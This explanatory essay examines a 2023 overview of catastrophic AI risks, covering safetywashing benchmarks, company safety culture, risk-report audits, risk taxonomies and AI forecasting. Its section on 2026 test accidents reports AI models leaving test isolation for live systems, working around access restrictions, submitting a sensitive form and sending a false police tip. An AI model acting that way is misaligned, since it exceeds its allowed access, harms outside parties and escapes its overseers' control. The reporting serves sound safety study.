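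- At least 30% of research scientists would work on safety. The authors report that researchers were publishing 50 papers on general capabilities for every paper on safety.

Proof of safety before training is the most demanding of these. The company that wants to build a model would have to show that it is safe, rather than leaving critics to show that it is dangerous. That would be hard because, as the paper itself says, new abilities often appear without warning. The 30% target is much easier to check but also easier to fake, since a company could meet it by relabeling existing projects as safety research.

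### Safety relative to capability

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call this kind of relabelling "safetywashing", meaning that an organization overstates its commitment to safety or presents gains in capability as gains in safety. They want safety research to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and companies to measure both. Their example is the common practice of training models to satisfy users' preferences. This makes toxic language rarer, but users also prefer smarter assistants, so the training also makes models better at planning and writing code.

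Suppose a new training method cuts an agent's rate of serious errors from 2% to 1% of tasks, but also makes the agent so useful that customers give it 300 tasks a day instead of 100. Serious errors rise from two a day to three, even though the error rate has halved. A more capable agent may also get harder tasks, where each error does more damage.

The demand would exclude too much if it were a strict rule. A method that improves both safety and capability may be worth having if other companies would soon reach the same capability anyway. Companies might also adopt such a method more readily, just as the carmakers would more readily adopt a brake that was both safe and smooth.

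### Measuring safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. Nine of the 12 authors worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks contributed the idea.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score.

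Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% when the rankings are identical, 0% when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

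| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
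| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the benchmarks largely rise with capability, so a company can raise its "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. The last rows are more worrying because more capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more about weapons.

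Safetywashing can happen by accident, for example when a measure of calibration also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, where lower is better, includes a term *c*(1 − *c*) for a model that is right with probability *c*. The first model gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure without that term.

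Companies don't always respect the limits a benchmark's creators set. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

The study has several weaknesses. A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something important, because some dangers shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise researchers to work on problems that will persist, which is sensible as long as the trend continues and the company can wait. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Researchers who study oversight use QuALITY's hard questions to test whether help from an AI system lets a weak judge answer more accurately. A model's own score on those questions was never a good measure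 of oversight, so its high correlation is neither surprising nor very damning.

With only 26 models, the lower correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives Discrim-Eval's 33.2% a 95% interval from about −7% to 64%, which extends well beyond the 40% threshold. The true interval is probably wider, because models from the same family are not independent. Ren and colleagues' least supported claim is that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm", since they tested benchmarks and not theories. They deserve credit for including their own benchmarks in the test. Hendrycks had co-written both ETHICS and ImageNet-A, an image test whose results had a 97.9% correlation with capability.

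The study can expose a company that advertises a more capable model as a safer one, but that is only part of the organizational problem. The 2023 overview also describes companies that publicize their dedication to safety while very few of their researchers work on it. Finding those companies would require payroll and budget records instead of benchmark scores.

### The risk officer who kept quiet

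*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contains a short story about a weak safety culture. A company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy regulators. The officer warns that the company's next model could help hackers, but the other executives reply that competitors do much less about safety, and the officer reluctantly signs off. A novice hacker then uses the model to get unusually far into a bank's network, and the company blocks that particular trick. When the officer asks to delay an even larger model, the chief executive says that everything turned out fine last time.

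The officer resigns but says nothing in public, because every employee had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. A more agreeable successor approves the plan, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Like NASA with the O-rings, the executives in the story treat a near miss as proof that the defences work.

The agreement turned out to be realistic. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions. Altman had signed them in April 2023, two months before the overview appeared. OpenAI said it had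 never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The outcome was better than in the story, mainly because some people refused to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, left without signing and expected to lose his equity. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned the same month and wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The episode shows that the company had discouraged the people best placed to warn about a dangerous model, and that its chief executive either knew or had failed to read what he was signing. It doesn't show that OpenAI released such a model.

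### Accidents during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then began searching its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases of its Claude models entering real organizations' systems during tests.

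Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and traces all four to tests built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

The layers of defense therefore failed from a shared cause. Anthropic had removed one safeguard on purpose and relied on isolation, which failed in the same way across tests from the same partner. Monitoring did not catch the problem in time. As at Chernobyl, the accident happened during a test meant to make the system safer.

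Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. It contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. A high-reliability organization would also study its near misses this thoroughly, but it would start before a competitor's accident prompted it to.

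Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "a failure of operational security" and two flaws in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Outside experts quoted in Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) put more weight on the security failure. Both explanations can be true, because a better-behaved model would have stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real, and a correctly configured test would have kept even a badly behaved model away from them.

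In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the impact minimal. In one case from July, according to Fortune and The Business Times, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, who learned of it two months later, called the delay "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was small, but a response plan that takes two months to reach the affected party would be too slow in an emergency.

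In its August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its models, Anthropic also disclosed its own mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, highlights a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists further errors, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, a mistake similar to OpenAI's reversed reward seven years earlier.

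None of these failures caused a catastrophe, but they support the overview's claim that skilled organizations with a stated commitment to safety still make elementary mistakes. Counting disclosures would be a poor way to rank companies, because it would make the most candid one look the worst.

### Outside checks

Companies' risk reports resemble the positive evidence of safety that the 2023 overview recommended, except that they come after training. Outside reviewers have accepted the reports' conclusions more readily than their arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

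Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar conclusion for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but because its models were too limited to cause it more than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the safety margin will shrink as models become more capable, even if the company makes no new mistakes.

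The review also shows how much outside auditors depend on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither. METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk was low in July but says Anthropic's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

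Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An AI auditor has to judge whether a company's informal argument is convincing, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against agreed standards. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can judge it too.

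### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate under the pressure the companies faced, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that staff who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. His complaint is therefore as much about the AI race as about management.

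Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, a personal judgement that no one can check against past cases. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Unlike the risk officer in the story, Hubinger could say this and keep his job. Such openness is one sign of a good safety culture, but it does little good if the organization doesn't act on the warning.

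David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The second claim has some support, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, although they did so after the summer's incidents. One former employee's opinion can't establish what a whole company is like, but Robinson was unusually well placed to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published.

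## Are the four sources of risk a sound classification?

Jacob Coxon's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI concerned both management and competition, so it fits two of the four categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* equally well. Whether such overlaps are a flaw depends on what the categories are for, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe them in two slightly different ways. Their introduction calls the four "risk sources that warrant intervention", while their conclusion calls them "proximate causes", meaning the causes closest to the harm. Malicious use is the intentional cause, AI races the environmental or structural one, organizational risk the accidental one, and rogue AIs the internal one.

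### Where the four causes come from

The overview credits this set of causes to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The three external causes are someone's deliberate act, a mistake and the system's environment, and the one internal cause is a change the system makes to itself. Combining the two stages with the four causes gives eight pathways.

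Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside dropped the timing and kept the four causes, but they put very different things under them:

| Cause | Yampolskiy's examples | Category of 2023 | The overview's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Military robots, sabotage, theft of source code | Malicious use | Bioterrorism, propaganda, mass surveillance |
| Environmental | A program hidden in an alien signal, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray | AI race | Autonomous weapons, companies that put profit before safety |
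| Accidental | Bugs, goals that conflict with human values | Organizational risk | Leaks, theft, weak safety culture |
| Internal | A self-improving system that abandons its built-in rules | Rogue AIs | Flawed objectives, drifting goals, deception |

The environmental cause changed the most. Yampolskiy listed nothing under it about competition between developers. Military robots moved from the intentional category to the structural one because the 2023 overview describes states that build them reluctantly, for fear of their rivals. Flawed objectives, which Yampolskiy counted as designers' mistakes, moved to the internal category because the system then pursues the wrong goal it was given.

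So much has been moved that the citation gives the fourfold scheme little independent support. Yampolskiy also put more weight on malice than the overview, which treats malicious use as one source among four. He thought AI made malevolent on purpose was the most dangerous kind, since a malicious designer can build in every other fault. He also warned that most problems could fit several of his categories, and he listed each one where he thought it most likely to occur.

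### What the scheme gains and loses

The older division sorts AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. In the overview, malicious use corresponds to misuse, and AI races take the place of structure. The overview splits accidents into organizational risk and rogue AIs.

That split is useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Suppose an AI system deletes a hospital's records. If its developers trained it to free up storage regardless of what it deleted, they need to train it on a better objective. If a technician connected it to the live records during a test, the hospital needs a stricter procedure. Calling both cases accidents hides this difference. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that researchers have concentrated on AI systems becoming too powerful or misaligned, and have studied far less whether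 the organizations building them are prone to drift towards failure. A separate category for organizations makes that neglect easier to see.

But Barkett and colleagues also trace the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters to shared "structural mechanisms". If they are right, organizational failures are structural too, and "accidental" is a poor label for them.

The overview narrows structure to competition, which leaves out other structural questions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked whether a technology blurs the line between attack and defence, spreads easily, or creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm. They mentioned monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as possible results. The overview covers some of these, but it puts job losses under AI races and mass surveillance under malicious use. Privacy can also disappear without a race or a malicious actor,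 if collecting data becomes so cheap that every shop collects a little more.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) shows the gap more clearly with a fictional story that none of the four categories fits well. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm, so they watch unemployed people more closely and arrest more of them, which further raises the algorithm's estimates of their risk. Nobody in the story is racing or wants to hurt anyone, and the algorithm has no goals that conflict with its users'. A critic could blame each employer's hiring policy, but the cycle would continue if only one employer changed it.

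### The stolen model

Suppose a company hears that a rival will launch a new model next month. It postpones its security work to launch first, and a thief copies its model. A criminal then uses the copy to lock hospitals out of their computers and demand a ransom.

If the categories describe proximate causes, the incident is malicious use, because the criminal's act comes last. However, the overview's summary of organizational risks includes AI systems "stolen by malicious actors", and its chapter on races covers companies that cut corners to beat a competitor. The incident therefore belongs in three of the four categories.

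The word "proximate" is much of the problem, because a race is almost never the last cause before the harm. Even in the overview's flash war, the last cause is a false alarm or a weapon that fires. A strict test of proximity would leave the race category nearly empty. It would also fit poorly with the guide Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a year earlier, in which they rejected the search for a single root cause. "Sources that warrant intervention" is a much better description, because it allows the stolen model to have three sources, each with its own remedy: police work against the criminal, an independent check on the company's security, and a rule that stops both companies from launching without such a check.

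Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside anticipated the overlap. Their short chapter on how the risks connect describes nearly the same chain, in which a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it. In another example, a race and weak management lead a research team to mistake gains in capability for gains in safety. Development speeds up, which intensifies the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the models, until a company releases one that nobody can control. They also point out that an arms race would make a loss of control deadlier because the weapons would be more powerful.

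This is a good reply to the objection that they overlooked the overlap, but it also means nobody can divide the total risk among the four categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race gives the company a 50% chance of postponing its security work. The chance of theft is 20% if it postpones the work and 2% if it doesn't, and half of all thefts lead to serious harm. The risk is then (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) × 0.5 = 5.5%. Without the race, the company would never postpone the work and the risk would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, which is 82% lower. A board that refused to postpone the work whatever its rivals did would achieve the same reduction. Police who caught every criminal in time would remove the whole risk. The three reductions add up to 264%, so they can't be each category's share of the risk.

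### Is structure a category or a level of explanation?

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) recommended treating structure as a "perspective" on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, and it is better to ask how much changing the actors' incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. They still thought it sometimes useful to talk about risks that arise mostly from structure. In a later comment, one of them was more doubtful, writing that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, that it is often a mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

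David Krueger, who had written ARCHES with Critch, made the much bolder claim in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Clarke and Whittlestone's objection applies if this is a claim about proportions. It makes more sense as a prediction that better incentives would prevent most of the danger. The comparison with climate change also shows why competition is too narrow a definition of structure, since drivers contribute to climate change without competing with each other.

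Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, agrees that structure is clearer as a perspective and that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He nevertheless sorts structural risks into three groups, and the stolen model belongs in all of them:

- Structural causes that come before the AI hazard: the rival's launch pushes the company to neglect security.
- AI systems that change the structure: the stolen model gives criminals skills that they previously lacked.
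- Feedback loops: frightened hospitals buy whatever AI defences they can get, which rewards the fastest developers and intensifies the race.

Kilian's examples include several that are not races. Many programmers share their work freely as a matter of principle, and a dangerous model could spread this way even if no developers were racing. He also describes a feedback loop between the United States and China. Mutual distrust contributed to American restrictions on advanced chips, which led to a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own. His framework covers far more than the overview's race category, but it may cover too much. He attributes structural risk to trust, power and incentives, at every level from the individual to the world, and it is hard to think of a human event that involves none of them. He admits that his sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

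Some of the confusion disappears if people say whether they are explaining one incident or the level of risk across an industry. When someone steals a model, stopping the thief would have prevented that theft. But suppose ten companies are in the same hurry, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of having a model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one company makes itself perfectly secure, the chance is still 61%. A rule that cuts every company's chance to 1% brings it down to about 10%. Both explanations can be correct, because the thief's actions explain the individual theft and the structural pressure on all the companies explains the high rate of theft.

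Structural causes therefore belong on a separate axis. An investigator could first record whether a malicious person, an accident or a rogue AI directly caused the harm, and then, in every case, look for the management and incentives that made it likely. The overview's simpler list has a practical advantage, because readers can't miss competition and management when they are given the same rank as rogue AI. The list is sound as a checklist of places to intervene, but it doesn't sort incidents into separate categories, and it has no obvious place for structural harms that don't involve a race.

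### What rival schemes do with structure

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, where correcting just one person or system would not have prevented the harm. This covers more than competition, and the paper names "incentives, culture, etc." as the main driver. Its strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is reasonable for a company's technical plan. But the overview, despite its narrower definition, is probably more useful to someone who wants to reduce structural risk, because it offers a chapter of remedies for AI races.

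Critch and Russell sort harms by accountability, using a decision tree. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is "diffusion of responsibility", their nearest equivalent to structural risk. If so, the remaining questions are whether the creators expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, or acted for a state. Critch and Russell designed the tree so that its six possible results cover every case. They thought Yampolskiy's scheme was not exhaustive, because it assumed that a system's creators share a single intention. But they concede that exhaustiveness guarantees little, since one could sort risks exhaustively by whether the day of the month is prime.

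One of the six types, "willful indifference", fills a gap in the four sources. The overview attributes putting profit before safety to competition, but a monopolist could do it too. In the story illustrating the type, a company's automated experiments show that it gains users when its products make people cause problems for each other that only the company can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is very profitable, and outside auditors can't make sense of the software. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* similarly placed negligence between accident and misuse.

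The stolen model is also hard to classify with the decision tree. The tree's questions concern the creators, and the company that created the model is accountable but meant no harm. The case therefore counts as willful indifference if the company foresaw a substantial danger, and as "worse than expected" if it foresaw only a large impact. Yet it also resembles the cases Critch and Russell discuss under "criminal weaponization", in which people repurpose someone else's product, for example by loading a delivery drone with explosives. Whichever type one chooses, the analysis leaves out the race, because the tree has no question about the creators' competitors once it has identified an accountable company.

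*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies risks by how a catastrophe unfolds instead of by its source. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one begins with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and each year it loses five to such disruptions and recovers three. After 20 years it has 60 points left, so a shock of 65 points destroys it, although it would have survived the same shock at the start. An investigator who looked only for the immediate cause would blame the shock and miss the disruptions that made it fatal.

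Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Several of these would count as malicious use or as results of a race, so her distinction cuts across the four categories. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside agree with part of her argument. They call ongoing harms and existential risks "deeply intertwined" and warn that ignoring ongoing harms could let society drift into danger. Her scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely one is. She also doesn't say how to tell when a society is close to the threshold.

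The AI Risk Repository, a database run mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares many such schemes. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted risks from existing classifications, and their March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The 2023 overview was the ninth most cited of those documents, with 225 citations by November 2025. The team sorts the risks by cause and, separately, by domain.

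The causal taxonomy, like the overview's four categories, adapts Yampolskiy's. Slattery and colleagues kept his classification by timing and divided his causes into entity (human, AI or other) and intent (intentional, unintentional or other). They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The remaining 20% fall under "other", which includes risks that arise from interactions between people and AI and risks whose source is unclear. The taxonomy has no category for the environment, so a risk from competition has to be coded as human, AI or other. The coders assigned every risk they coded from the overview to humans or AI systems. A race that nobody wanted could therefore get the same code as an engineer's careless mistake.

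Competition reappears in the domain taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 classification of the risks of language models and found that competition and failures of governance were among the most common risks that did not fit, so they added a subdomain for each. "Competitive dynamics" covers races in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers regulation and oversight that fall behind the technology. The broader domain that contains both appears in over 75% of the documents, but it also includes inequality, employment and environmental damage, so that figure does not show how many documents discuss races. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a 2025 conference report, described competitive dynamics as an emerging area, based on the repository's first version, which had 777 risks from 43 documents.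 Risks from interactions among several AI systems, which have their own subdomain, appear in only 7% of the current documents.

These percentages measure how often documents mention a risk, not how likely or severe it is, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The placement of competition is more revealing than any of the counts. Slattery and colleagues designed the domain taxonomy to classify harms and the causal taxonomy to classify their origins. An AI race harms people mainly by causing something else to go wrong, yet it is named only in the domain taxonomy.

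## What became of the research problems listed under systemic safety?

The systemic safety heading listed things for ML researchers to build, and by late 2026 researchers had built many of them. AI systems can find and patch many software flaws in under an hour, and teams of them forecast world events about as well as teams of experts. Much less of the work has dealt with the institutions that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to help.

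### Finding and patching software flaws

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested AI systems for cyber defense in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real open-source programs, for 63 flaws that the organizers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Systems in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

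A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA compares that cost with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because a company pays a bounty only for a real flaw, whereas a task in the contest cost money even if a system found nothing.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, an older language still used for much of the world's basic software. The systems had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws, so results on planted flaws may be a poor guide to results on real ones, though six flaws are too few to establish much.

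The contest also departed from the idea that cyberdefence research should be clearly defensive. In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside wanted "detectors and not automated pentesters" (pentesters test a system by trying to break in). The contest's systems searched for flaws and earned points for proving that a flaw was real. DARPA saw signs that this made them better at defence, because a system that had just found a flaw could sometimes write a patch where other methods struggled. But DARPA also arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so an attacker can use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

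The contest did not test its defenders against AI attackers, so it doesn't settle whether defence has kept pace with attack. Its results do show why attackers have an advantage, since one unpatched flaw may be all they need. An attacker with the same tools could find the same 54 flaws, and 11 of them would remain even if the software's owners installed all 43 patches.

Many defenders also seem to have been behind in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. These cases don't show how well an organization with the newest AI defences would have done.

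### The dispute over CAIS's forecaster

CAIS did its own work on forecasting. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that gives a probability for any event a user asks about. Hendrycks was one of the paper's five authors. The program searches for news and opinion articles, summarizes the facts, lists reasons for and against the event, and weighs them. It then adjusts for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, checks its tentative answer and gives a final probability.

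Phan and colleagues tested the program on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The events happened after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the program could read only articles from before a set date. The program was 87.7% accurate, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate, a difference of about one question. Phan and colleagues reasoned that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a program that matches a crowd is superhuman too.

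Critics disputed both the word and the numbers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, compares the Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome. FiveThirtyNine scored 0.0934 and the crowd a slightly worse 0.0952. But the program's score came after Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment of its probabilities that nobody applied to the crowd's. Without the adjustment it scored 0.0999, behind the crowd by more than twice its adjusted lead.

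The program may also have had access to some of the answers. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* makes the general objection that information can leak into any test on past events, through the model's training or through the articles it retrieves. For example, a search engine may list an article under its original date even though the publisher later added the outcome. The researcher Danny Halawi checked the program informally on other questions and could not reproduce the result. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reader offered bets that the program would do worse than advertised on future events.

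The critics were right that the test couldn't support the claim. Still, tying with a crowd was impressive for a model that CAIS had given only instructions and a search engine, with no further training.

### Models against expert forecasters

Predicting future events, as in the bets the reader offered, is a better test because nobody can leak the outcomes. Metaculus runs such tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs ("bots") compete with one another and with professional human forecasters ("Pros").

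In spring 2026, Metaculus put 297 questions to 173 bots. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions could not affect the choice. It then combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median.

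*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for every season in which it was compared with the Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
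| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly caught up. The best individual Pros were still ahead of the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to the team soon stops helping because the weaker ones lower its score. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

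The Forecasting Research Institute runs a second comparison, ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still beat every model. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before.

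ForecastBench is the weaker evidence of the two because its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. The models now answer different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually come out ahead by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one winning would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges the old baseline, claims only parity, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

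Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

### Forecasts in a crisis

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted forecasts for leaders who must make quick decisions in turbulent, fast-changing situations. Most test questions are about calmer situations. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for including market questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can answer such questions largely from databases. Good Judgment says that decision-makers bring it new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

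Average scores are also a poor measure of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. Suppose that one crisis in 100 leads to war. A forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of war gets an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always gives the correct 1% gets 0.0099. Their tournament scores would be almost identical, but only the second would give a leader any reason for caution. Hendrycks and Woodside mentioned a related criticism in 2022, that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to measure how well a system predicts such events.

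FiveThirtyNine was also less suited to this purpose because it did poorly on very recent events. Weeks after Joe Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race, it still treated him as a candidate unless its search found newer articles. Later systems, such as Cassi's, filter their sources for recency, which should help. Leaders may also trust a machine's forecast too readily. Phan and colleagues warned of this "automation bias" and added that forecasts can neglect unlikely disasters or be self-fulfilling.

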